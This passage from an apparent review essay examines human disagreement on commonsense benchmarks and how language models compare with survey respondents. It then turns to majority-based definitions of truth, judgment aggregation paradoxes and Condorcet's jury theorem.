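If the split came from settled beliefs, nearly everybody would repeat their answer if asked again. Kejriwal and colleagues couldn't check this because they never showed a worker the same sentence twice. Researchers more often screen people for carelessness. Nie and colleagues tested people on five easy pairs before letting them label the SNLI and MNLI pairs, and about 40% failed. They later mixed in more easy pairs and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. The disagreement in their dataset, ChaosNLI, comes from people who passed these checks.

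Confidence ratings can also help, because someone who is guessing should report low confidence. Ying and colleagues found that on some irony and fantasy questions, answers clustered at both ends of the scale and people were confident in them. They compare this to The Dress, a photograph that became famous because people confidently disagreed about its colours. Averaging such answers gives a result near the middle, which looks like uncertainty although hardly anyone is uncertain.

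People can misread a question and still be confident in their answer. One of the irony items on which people split was "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." The joke depends on noticing that "one" means a life, and a reader who misses this may confidently rate the remark as sincere. Different readings of a word can also produce a second cluster of answers, though random slips are unlikely to. One of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's clearest splits was over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

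Written reasons can separate these cases. Someone who says the woman with headphones is listening to music because that is what headphones are for has stated a missing premise, while someone who says she is singing has misread the sentence. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) draws on VariErr, which covers 500 of the MNLI pairs and uses two rounds of annotation to mark each label as an error or genuine variation. The paper also uses a related project that sorted 1,799 explanations for these pairs into eight categories. However, reasons take longer to collect than labels, and people may make them up after answering.

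### Disagreement or bad questions

Test designers could reply that low agreement only shows that some of their questions are bad. This is true of some tests, and disputed labels in those tests are poor evidence about common sense. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) examined HellaSwag, where models pick the best continuation of a short text. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 10,042 questions and had people check a sample. Gemini flagged 8% of the questions for having more than one correct answer and 85% for having a wildly implausible wrong one. When the researchers removed the text to be continued, about 68% of the tested models' predictions stayed the same.

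Everyday questions also seem harder to write clearly than academic ones. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a small model flagged 18.4% of the items in CommonsenseQA as having unclear questions or answers, compared with 2.8% in MMLU, a test of mostly academic subjects. These flags only pick out items for people to review.

Palta and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they inspected the 56 questions whose labelled answer was not the top-rated one, along with 56 others. The mismatched questions had many more flaws, most often ambiguity or answers that didn't fit the question, while most of the others had no obvious problem. But Palta and colleagues called a question ambiguous if choosing an answer required any unstated assumption. By that definition, the birthday question is ambiguous, and so are many questions people type into chatbots. A designer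 could remove the ambiguity from the birthday question by adding that guests in this family always bring presents. Ruth and Owen would then agree, but the question would no longer test what a system does when that premise is missing.

Adding context doesn't always produce agreement either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people about pairs of words, then about the same words in sentences, then in paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking", but they split after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts are more tiring, which may explain part of the increase, and the paragraphs came from Wikipedia, so they weren't written to supply the missing premise.

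If designers deleted every question on which people disagree, a system that wrongly assumes everyone agrees about everything could still get full marks, because people mostly agree on the questions that remain. Deleting the disputed questions would still remove many bad ones and make scores easier to interpret.

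## Comparisons between models' everyday beliefs and people's

Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of many people instead of keeping a disputed label or deleting the question. Nguyen and colleagues did this by asking 35 language models about the 4,407 claims from Whiting and Watts's survey. Their results matter for grading models and also for some methods of modelling disagreement, including the one Cotnareanu and colleagues tested. These methods simulate people by prompting a model many times, so they need the model's answers to vary as people's beliefs do.

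### Models as single respondents

Nguyen and colleagues asked each model the survey's two questions, about its own view and most people's, in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other. They then scored the models the same way Whiting and Watts had scored people. When they compared a model with a person, they used only the 50 claims that person had rated.

Of the 35 models, 25 fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B from April 2024, ranked above 64.5% of people. It scored 82.3% over all the claims. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, scored 80.4%, and GPT-5, the newest model in the study (August 2025), scored 75.7%. Within a family of models, however, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 8.6 percentage points.

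The scores had no clear connection with how much users like a model. The researchers had ratings for 24 of the models from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.22, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.57, so a moderate connection is still possible.

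GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 72% of the claims but correctly predicted the majority's view on 80%. So on at least 7% of the claims, it gave the minority answer while correctly predicting that most people would answer differently. Across all the models, a model's own answer differed from its prediction of the majority's about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. In these cases, the models did not assume that everyone shared their answer. But a yes-or-no prediction about "most people" doesn't distinguish an estimate of 55% agreement from one of 99%.

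Some of the disagreement with the majority probably comes from how a model interprets a claim. When asked to explain its answers, GPT-4o sometimes agreed that people open a window when they feel hot, because many do, and sometimes disagreed, because some people use a fan or air conditioning instead. The people in the survey faced the same ambiguity.

The scoring also favours people slightly, because each person's own answer helped to decide the majority view. If the other raters split 11 to 11, the last person's answer is always in the majority. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by giving each model a vote too. The models' scores rose by only one or two points and their order hardly changed. Going by the overall scores, only one more model, a January 2024 version of GPT-4, would pass the median person.

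### One model as a whole population

In the second comparison, the researchers treated each model as a population of simulated respondents, as if each repeated answer came from a different person. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 90%, they counted 90% of its population as agreeing. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, they asked each question between 23 and 50 times and counted the answers. They then calculated each claim's commonsensicality score within the simulated population and compared it with the claim's score among people.

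The simulated populations shared some broad tendencies with people. For example, most of those examined in detail agreed more about the physical world than about social life. But the population from Gemini Pro 1.0 found figures of speech more commonsensical than literal statements, whereas people found the opposite.

The models' scores for individual claims matched people's poorly. The correlation with people's scores was 0.43 for the best models, 0.13 for GPT-4o and −0.06 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample.

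The models' shortfall is larger than a comparison of 0.43 with 0.60 suggests. Each half of the sample had only about 12 ratings per claim, but the researchers compared the models with the full sample of about 23, which is less noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, estimates the reliability of the full sample as

$$\frac{2 \times 0.60}{1 + 0.60} = 0.75.$$

A model that matched the underlying population perfectly would then correlate with the sample at roughly $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87.

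The best single model explained 17% of the variance in people's scores, and a statistical combination of all 35 explained 36%. By the same rough calculation, about 75% could be explained. The combination also required people's answers to some of the claims to set each model's weight.

One reason for the poor match is that many models gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% even where people were split. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the birthday question 99% of the time, while only 60% of people do. A sample of 50 people would include about 20 who answer "no", as Owen does, but 50 answers from the model would more often than not all be "yes".

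Sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely, would produce a few more dissenting answers. Nguyen and colleagues used the usual value of 1 and acknowledge that another might fit people better. Doubling it would reduce a 99% "yes" to about 91%. But the same drop would apply to every claim that started at 99%, so it could not separate the claims that divide people from those that everyone accepts.

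The wording of the prompt also matters. The researchers repeated the test on three models with an added instruction to answer as an independent survey participant and disregard what the researchers might want to hear.

| Model, with date of version | Individual score, original prompt | Individual score, added instruction | Correlation with people, original prompt | Correlation with people, added instruction |
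|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 77% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 81% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 75% | 81% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The instruction raised GPT-4o's score from below the median person's 79% to above it and lowered GPT-3.5's by 13 points. The number of models below the human median therefore depends partly on the prompt. The result for populations depends less on the prompt, since no model in the table came close to matching people under either one.

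### Why training may narrow a model's answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train it on example conversations, and usually on people's preferences between answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this later training makes the probabilities more extreme, but they couldn't test this because all 35 of their models had already been trained to follow instructions.

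There is a mathematical reason to expect preference training to have this effect. In a common form of it, the model gains a reward for answers that raters like and pays a penalty for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If $p(y)$ is the earlier probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, the best the model can do is to give each answer a new probability proportional to

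$$p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to favour answers that a base model finds more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose that the reward reflects only this taste for the typical, so that $r(y) = a \ln p(y)$ for some number $a$. The new probability is then proportional to $p(y)^{1 + a/\beta}$. If the base model answers the birthday question "yes" 60% of the time and $a/\beta$ is 4, the trained model will answer "yes" with a probability of

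$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 0.88.$$

Raters only have to prefer, on average, the answer that sounds more usual; they don't need to believe that everyone brings presents. A chatbot's users often want that answer too, since someone asking for advice would rather have the best answer than a random one. But it becomes a problem when researchers treat the model's answers as if they came from a population of people.

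*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this later training on 13 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-trained version. The models predicted how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including ChaosNLI. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than giving every option an equal share. Where people mostly agreed, the later training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions the trained models did worse than the base models. For a yes-or-no question, the benefit disappeared at a split of about 76 to 24. That is close to the level of agreement on a typical claim in Whiting and Watts's survey, and a 60–40 split over presents would be well within the range where the training lowers the score.

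Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from their word probabilities but had the trained models write out percentages. Some of the gain on questions where people agree may therefore come from this difference in method. They also estimated that training improved the score by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed the task better, and lowered it by 1.7 points by making the predictions less spread out.

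In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured the narrowing in newer models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. He gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of their answers, compared with 31% of the first answers people gave in an earlier study. Across 20 such categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that identical answers prove little without a human comparison, because people also give the same answer to some prompts, such as "as busy as a ...". Naming a tree doesn't express a belief about trees, though, and a model that always answers "oak" could still accurately predict what other people would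 say.

The training that follows the base model seems to narrow models' answers, but preference training may not be the main cause. Parikh followed one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training and counted how often it gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models. The share rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after training on example conversations, then to 58% after preference training, and was 57% at the end. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that one model lost most of its variety when it learned from examples, while a related model did so when it learned from preferences.

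### Asking a model for percentages

A model's own answer can differ from its estimate of other people's answers, so the simplest remedy is to ask it what percentage of people would give each answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared this method with using the model's word probabilities as the estimate. Three open models predicted how people in 66 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs and values.

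The written percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 and the word probabilities between 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also measured how evenly the answers were spread, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all options are equally common). People's answers averaged 0.77, the percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the word probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51. The percentages therefore slightly overstated how much people disagreed, while the word probabilities greatly understated it.

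A model that spreads its percentages evenly can also score well by luck. When one model was not told to imitate any country, its percentages matched answers from Mongolia better than those from almost any other country, although its training text contained virtually no Mongolian. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so a model that gave the options similar percentages on every question would match them well.

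When the models had to imitate a particular country, the answer to which they assigned the highest percentage in writing differed from their most probable answer on 37% of the questions. Asking a model for percentages and collecting its answers in character can therefore give different results for the same country. Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two. Across six models and three other sets of questions, this raised the agreement between the top answers from 72% to 96%, but it also raised the average distance from people's real answers from 29% to 34%, where 0% would be a perfect match.

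### How many people a current model is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked sixteen models for percentages, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. If a share $\theta_k$ of the population would choose option $k$, a random sample of $n$ people has an expected squared error of

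$$\frac{V}{n}, \qquad \text{where } V = \sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k).$$

They average $V$ over many questions and divide the result by $G$, the model's average squared error. This ratio, $r = V/G$, is the number of people the model is equivalent to.

On 961 questions from established surveys, the models estimated how people's answers were divided as accurately as a sample of between 6 and 23 people would. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, matching a sample of 23, which would typically misjudge a 60–40 split by about 10 percentage points. Assuming an equal share for every option was as accurate as a sample of 4 people, and using the real answers of a different population was as accurate as a sample of 10.

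The models may have seen some of these survey results in training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on the General Social Survey, a widely cited American study, but between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes. The researchers therefore added 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training. On these, the models were worth between 7 and 49 people. The higher figures are probably due to the polls taking place mainly in the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. Any new test on Whiting and Watts's claims would also have to allow for models having seen the published answers.

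The best model's estimates were about as accurate as those from a sample of as many people as rated each claim in Whiting and Watts's survey. If it did equally well on everyday beliefs, its estimate for a claim would be about as accurate as theirs. But we can't assume that it would, because the surveys it was tested on mostly ask about politics and social attitudes. Although the model was this accurate on average, it also made some large mistakes, and a tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error.

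One objection to the study by Nguyen and colleagues is that nearly all its raters were American. Results from Bang and colleagues suggest that a more international sample would have made the models look worse. In their study, even the best model was equivalent to only 13 to 17 people on surveys from Africa and Latin America and on a collection of questions from around the world.

A second objection is that newer models have replaced the 35 in the study, most of which date from 2023 and 2024. Newer and larger models predict survey answers better, but their own answers haven't clearly become more varied. Parikh found that the answers of successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to those of other models, while the answers of some recent Claude models moved further away. A newer model may therefore estimate more accurately what percentage of people give each answer without being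 better at simulating respondents.

Using several models adds little variety because they tend to make the same errors. If the sixteen models' errors had been unrelated, combining them would have been as informative as 207 people, but it was only as informative as 25. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that people agree. The older models that Nguyen and colleagues tested gained more from being combined, perhaps because they differed more in quality and in how extreme their probabilities were.

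### Personas, interviews and training on surveys

Researchers often try to make simulated respondents more varied by giving each a persona, such as a 60-year-old Republican woman with a college degree. This can reproduce differences between groups, but it tends to make each group too uniform. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared simulated answers about abortion with those in a large American election survey. In 40% of the real subgroups, more than 95% of people gave the same answer. The same was true of 80% of the subgroups simulated with GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

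Newer models have the same problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, based personas on 2,012 people in Singapore and had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions 30 times as each of them. The answers were moderately accurate on average but varied too little. Bang and colleagues found that simulating sixteen personas did not consistently beat asking the model once for percentages.

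Hu and colleagues found that predictions for specific groups were less accurate than those for whole populations. The drop was between one and five points for the five best models, and almost ten for groups defined by how religious they are. They deliberately picked questions on which groups differ, so the drop would usually be smaller on other questions. A persona also can't capture differences within a group. If Ruth and Owen were siblings of similar age, education and politics, their personas would be almost the same.

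More personal detail helps models predict people's answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes a project that based each simulated person on a two-hour interview with a real one. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers when asked again. But a researcher who can interview someone for two hours could ask about their everyday beliefs directly.

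Training on survey answers can also bring a model's spread of answers closer to people's, according to studies cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026). Further training can correct answers that are too varied as well, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The choice of data matters, though. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur, a Llama model trained on the results of psychology experiments, kept the base model's ability to predict divided answers but scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-trained Llama.

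The largest gains in the study by Bang and colleagues came from putting real survey results in the prompt. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people without these results and about 50 when it had the results for half of the other questions. For subgroups, such as younger voters, its worth rose from 27 to 163 people when the prompt included the result for the whole population. Most of the subgroup gain comes from simple arithmetic. If a model overestimates support by ten points both among young voters and overall, comparing its overall estimate with the real result shows the ten-point error, which can then be subtracted from the estimate for young voters.

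Researchers surveying everyday beliefs could likewise ask people about some claims and have a model estimate the rest. But Bang and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of interviews, asking a few people every question worked better than skipping half of the questions.

### Whether the answers belong to one person

All of these measures treat each question separately, so they don't test whether a simulated person's answers fit together as a real person's do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which neither personas nor training on surveys reproduced the correlations between people's answers to the World Values Survey. Simulated correlations can be too weak or too strong. In another study it cites, simulated philosophers' views on different questions were more closely linked than those of real philosophers. Lam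 and colleagues mapped which answers tended to go together among their Singaporean respondents, and the map for the simulated respondents looked very different.

Simulated people may also change their minds differently from real ones. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes models that were given the profiles of people in an experiment and accurately reproduced how confident those people were in their religious and scientific beliefs. When a trusted expert then admitted that it was a mystery how something worked, the real people became less confident in their religious beliefs, but the simulated ones did not.

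## What follows from calling a conclusion true when most belief profiles support it

Instead of looking for premises that everyone accepts, Cotnareanu and colleagues count people. The abductive probability of a statement is the share of people who would conclude that it is true, each reasoning from the stated premises and their own beliefs:

$$\mathrm{AP}(S,c) = E_R\big[\,\mathbf{1}[\,S \wedge L(R) \vdash c\,]\,\big].$$

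Here $R$ is a person picked at random, $L(R)$ is that person's belief profile, $S$ is the set of stated premises and $c$ is the statement being judged. The bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for Ruth, because her beliefs and the invitation together entail that the guest should bring a gift, and 0 for Owen. $E_R$ is the average over everyone who might have been picked. If sixty of a hundred guests reason like Ruth and forty like Owen, the abductive probability is 0.6. A statement is "abductively true" if more people would conclude that it is true than that it is false.

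Unlike the scores in LLM-TRes, this number has a clear meaning, because we know that the random part is which person we pick. We also calculate it without multiplying step scores, and it counts all guests who reach the same answer, even if their reasons differ.

### People who have no answer

The definition compares how many people say "true" with how many say "false". Cotnareanu and colleagues' algorithm, which builds on this definition, checks whether the estimated abductive probability is above one half. The two tests give the same result if everyone has an answer, but their results can differ if some people don't.

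Suppose 40% of guests conclude that they should bring a gift, 25% conclude that they need not, and 35% can't decide. More guests say "true" than "false", so the statement passes the first test, but it fails the second because its abductive probability is only 0.40. The opposite statement, at 0.25, also fails the second test, so neither would count as true.

Cotnareanu and colleagues avoid this in their formal definition by picking $R$ only from people whose profiles settle the question. The undecided 35% drop out, and the abductive probability becomes 40/65, or about 62%. If $t$ people say "true" and $f$ say "false", then $t/(t+f)$ exceeds one half exactly when $t > f$, so the two tests always agree.

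The drawback is that the abductive probability no longer shows how many people have a view. If 4% say "true", 1% say "false" and 95% are undecided, it is 80%, the same as if 80% said "true" and 20% said "false".

People may also be undecided for a good reason, such as wanting to know how close the friendship is. Suppose the invitation turns out to come from a colleague the guest hardly knows, and all of the undecided 35% conclude that there is no need to bring anything, while everyone else keeps their answer. The abductive probability then falls from 62% to 40%, and the verdict changes from "true" to "false". Leaving out undecided people therefore gives more weight to those who would answer without the missing detail than to those who would ask for it.

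### Why a few beliefs are enough

Nobody could write down a full belief profile, but one or two beliefs usually settle a question. An interviewer could ask a randomly chosen guest about one belief at a time and stop as soon as the answers, together with the invitation, entail a yes or a no. If Ruth says that guests should bring a gift unless the host has asked them not to, the interviewer can stop there. As in Cotnareanu and colleagues' proof for ARGOS, extra premises never remove a conclusion, so Ruth's other beliefs can't undo her answer. They could only add the opposite conclusion, in which case her beliefs and the invitation would contradict each other.

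The argument requires each profile to be consistent with the stated premises as well as with itself, but Cotnareanu and colleagues rule out only contradictions within a profile. A guest might believe that every birthday invitation mentions gifts. This belief is consistent in itself but contradicts the stated premise that this invitation doesn't mention them. Since everything follows from a contradiction, this guest would count as concluding both that a gift is required and that it isn't.

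With that condition in place, they prove that stopping early doesn't change the share of people who reach each verdict. Write $l$ for a full profile, $p(l)$ for the share of people who have it, and $\hat l$ for the part the interviewer has heard by the time the interview stops. Once we fix the order of the questions, every full profile leads to exactly one stopping point, which we can write as $l \to \hat l$. Then

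$$\sum_{l} \mathbf{1}[S\wedge l\vdash c]\;p(l) \;=\; \sum_{\hat l}\mathbf{1}[S\wedge \hat l\vdash c]\sum_{l\,\to\,\hat l}p(l) \;=\; \sum_{\hat l}\mathbf{1}[S\wedge\hat l\vdash c]\;p(\hat l).$$

The left side is the abductive probability. The first step groups people whose interviews stop at the same point and replaces each person's full profile with the part the interviewer heard, which gives the same verdict. The second step adds up the people in each group to get the probability that an interview stops there. The right side is the share of interviews that end in "yes".

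Suppose thirty guests would bring a present only because it is the custom, twenty only because it pleases the host, and ten for both reasons. The other forty hold Owen's rule. Each of these beliefs settles the question by itself. The interviewer can ask about them in any order.

| Order of questions | Average number of questions | Interviews ending in "yes" | "Yes" among interviews that end within two questions |
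|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, pleasing the host, Owen's rule | 2.0 | 60% | 100% |
| Pleasing the host, custom, Owen's rule | 2.1 | 60% | 100% |
| Owen's rule, custom, pleasing the host | 1.8 | 60% | 50% |

The order affects how long the interviews take but not how many end in "yes", so Cotnareanu and colleagues can look for an order that reaches a conclusion quickly. But the last column shows that the proof no longer holds when the number of questions is limited. With a limit of two, the first order loses everyone who would have said no, while the third loses twenty of the sixty who would have said yes.

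The proof also requires each new belief to come from people who gave the same answers to the earlier questions. If the interviewer asked a different guest each question, the answers could form a profile that no guest has.

The last condition concerns how the interviewer chooses the next question. Cotnareanu and colleagues allow a fixed order, or one that depends on the earlier answers by a fixed rule. This is stricter than necessary, since tossing a coin between two such orders would still give the right share if each of them does. But the result is distorted if the interviewer hears several answers and keeps the most convenient one. Suppose 40% of guests would say yes after one question and 60% would say no after two. If the interviewer talks to three guests at a time and keeps only the quickest interview, the result is "yes" whenever at least one of the three would say yes. This happens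 with probability $1-0.6^3$, or 78%, although most guests would say no.

### Voting on premises and voting on conclusions

We calculate an abductive probability by letting each person reason to a conclusion and then counting the conclusions. A designer could instead count how many people accept each premise, keep the premises that most people accept, and have a solver work out what follows from them. A database of everyday claims, each accepted by most people in a survey, would produce answers this way.

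The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose all guests agree that they should bring a gift exactly when two things are true: hosts who say nothing about presents would like one ($p$), and guests should bring whatever the host would like ($q$). The guests form three equal-sized groups.

| Group | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | yes | yes |
| Second third | yes | no | no |
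| Last third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two thirds of the guests accept each premise, so a vote on the premises leads to "bring a gift". But only one third accept both, so the abductive probability is 1/3 and the statement is abductively false. Cotnareanu and colleagues object to the step in LLM-TRes that would multiply the two shares. Here the product is 4/9, which doesn't match the support for either premise or for the conclusion.

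*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken one. If the judges vote on liability, they find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If they vote on each point and apply the law to the results, the defendant is liable. Lawyers call this conflict between the two voting methods the doctrinal paradox.

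In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They would give it up if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise wins by two votes to one. A vote on the premises would therefore commit the workers to a sacrifice that each of them rejects.

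Premise voting can also miss a conclusion that most people accept. If some guests would bring a present only because it is the custom and others only to please the host, each reason may fall short of a majority even though most guests would bring a present.

Voting on premises makes sense in a court, because the law fixes the premises and the parties are owed reasons. Everyday questions have no fixed premises, and List and Pettit point out that people differ over which claims they treat as premises. A guest who is sure that nobody owes a colleague a present may reject whichever premise implies otherwise. Counting conclusions is therefore clearly better for predicting what most people would conclude. It is less useful for explaining the answer, because a majority can accept a conclusion even when no single reason for it has majority support.

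A third method, which computer scientists call belief merging, combines everyone's beliefs into one consistent set before drawing any conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies it to the three judges. One version chooses the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the judges' own answers. Accepting both points requires four changes, as does accepting only the first or only the second, while rejecting both requires five. The first three options tie, and the defendant is liable only if both points are accepted, so merging doesn't settle the case either.

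### Majority verdicts that contradict each other

Counting conclusions avoids the choice between methods for a single question, but a person may ask a chatbot several related questions. If the chatbot gave the abductive verdict each time, then given the guests in the table, it would say that hosts who say nothing would like a present, that guests should bring whatever the host would like, and that the guest need not bring a present. Most people agree with each answer, but the three can't all be right, and no guest holds all of them. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing this problem, the discursive dilemma, from the doctrinal paradox.

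If everyone has an answer to every question, such a conflict needs at least three majority claims. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one person accepts both of their claims. That person's beliefs are consistent, so the two claims cannot contradict each other.

List and Pettit prove that other voting rules have the same problem. They consider rules that can handle any combination of consistent individual views, treat all people alike, and treat all claims alike, so that the verdict on each claim depends only on who accepts it. No such rule can always produce verdicts that answer every question, contain no contradiction and include everything that follows from them.

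The table proves this for three people, one from each group. Two accept $p$, two accept $q$, and two accept "not both". The rule must treat these three claims alike, so it accepts all or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "both". But "both" implies $p$, which the rule has rejected.

Abductive verdicts treat all people alike and all claims alike, so they must fail in one of these ways. They fail by rejecting some claims that follow from the ones they accept. For example, the verdict can be "true" for $p$ and for $q$ but "false" for "$p$ and $q$". List and Pettit think a group could hardly act on such judgments. The problem matters more for a chatbot that builds on its earlier answers than for a program that answers each question separately.

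Requiring a larger majority prevents contradictions. For $k$ claims, List and Pettit report a result that puts the threshold at more than $(k-1)/k$ of the people. Fewer than one in $k$ people then reject each accepted claim, so the people who reject at least one can't make up the whole population. At least one person therefore accepts all the claims, and since that person's beliefs are consistent, the claims are too. Support must exceed two thirds for three claims and 99% for a hundred. A 99% threshold comes close to assuming universal agreement again, and the system would have no answer to most disputed questions.

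List and Pettit also describe a case in which we can line people up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every claim, so the majority's verdicts are as consistent as that person's beliefs. We might be able to line guests up this way if they differed only in how generous they think one should be. We can't do it for the three groups in the table, since no order puts the supporters of $p$, of $q$ and of both each at one end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another remedy, which is to adopt all the answers of whichever person differs least from everyone else. That person's answers are consistent, but they may differ from the majority's on some questions.

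Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, trace the problem to the cut-off. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability of 99% would accept that each ticket will lose, and would have to conclude that no ticket will win. Similarly, if a hundred guests consider a hundred claims and each guest rejects just one, different from everyone else's, every claim has 99% support but no guest accepts them all. Douven and Romeijn show that the problem persists for a large class of rules that let the verdict on one claim depend on people's views about others.

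The shares themselves don't conflict. It is possible for 99% of people to accept each claim and for 0% to accept all of them, just as two thirds can accept $p$, two thirds can accept $q$ and one third can accept both. A chatbot could report these shares without contradicting itself.

However, this is guaranteed only if the shares for different questions come from the same people, and leaving out the undecided breaks that condition. Suppose forty guests accept $p$ and have no view on $q$, forty accept $q$ and have no view on $p$, and twenty reject both. Among those with a view, two thirds accept $p$ and two thirds accept $q$. Only the last twenty have views that settle "$p$ and $q$", and they all reject it, so its share is 0%. If the same two-thirds shares came from a population where everyone had a view on both questions, at least a third would have to accept both.

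### Majority belief and truth

Suppose 70% of people believe that shaved hair grows back thicker. Shaving doesn't thicken hair, but the statement would still be abductively true. Cotnareanu and colleagues accept this consequence. They define truth in their problem as an average over reasoners, and say the right question is "which would most say is correct?"

The verdict "true" for the claim that shaving thickens hair accurately predicts what most people would say, and a survey could confirm this. But the verdict is also meant to be presented to the user as the "correct" answer. Someone who asks whether shaving thickens hair wants to know about hair, not about what most people believe. If the program prints only "true", the user can't tell which question has been answered.

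They could also reply that some questions have no further fact for the majority to get wrong, which is most plausible for matters of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that this is controversial for moral questions, but someone who doesn't believe in moral facts independent of society can still think that an answer can be correct. A custom that a group has established may be enough. If a circle of friends has come to expect presents, a guest who thinks they don't expect them is wrong about the custom, even if no deeper fact makes the custom right.

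The definition suits questions like "is this rude?" far better than questions of fact like "does this thicken hair?" The formula is the same for both, so a designer would need another way to recognise questions of fact and look up the answers.

### When a majority is evidence

A majority can also be a good guide to a fact that doesn't depend on what people believe. The classic argument is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that voters make errors independently, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority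 is right about 2% of the time. Every voter must also choose one of the two answers, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out, so the theorem has no place for undecided people either.

Independence is a demanding condition, because voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, many people have felt that stubble is coarse, and this misleads them all about how hair grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem in which people share evidence that is sometimes misleading. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their chance of being right can't exceed the chance that the shared evidence supports the right answer.

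The theorem could help answer whether hosts who say nothing about presents usually want them, which is the factual part of the birthday question. Guests who have been to different parties have partly separate evidence about this and are probably right more often than wrong, so a large majority among them would be good evidence. The theorem wouldn't help answer whether guests owe the host a present, unless that question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote.

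Condorcet's theorem also fits poorly with the reason for introducing belief profiles. In his model, everyone who votes against the correct answer has made an error, whereas Cotnareanu and colleagues set errors aside. A designer who used the theorem to justify answering "yes" would be treating Owen as mistaken.

Even where the theorem applies, a bare majority verdict discards useful information. If each voter is right with probability $p$ and the majority wins by $d$ votes, the probability that the majority is right is

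$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}.$$

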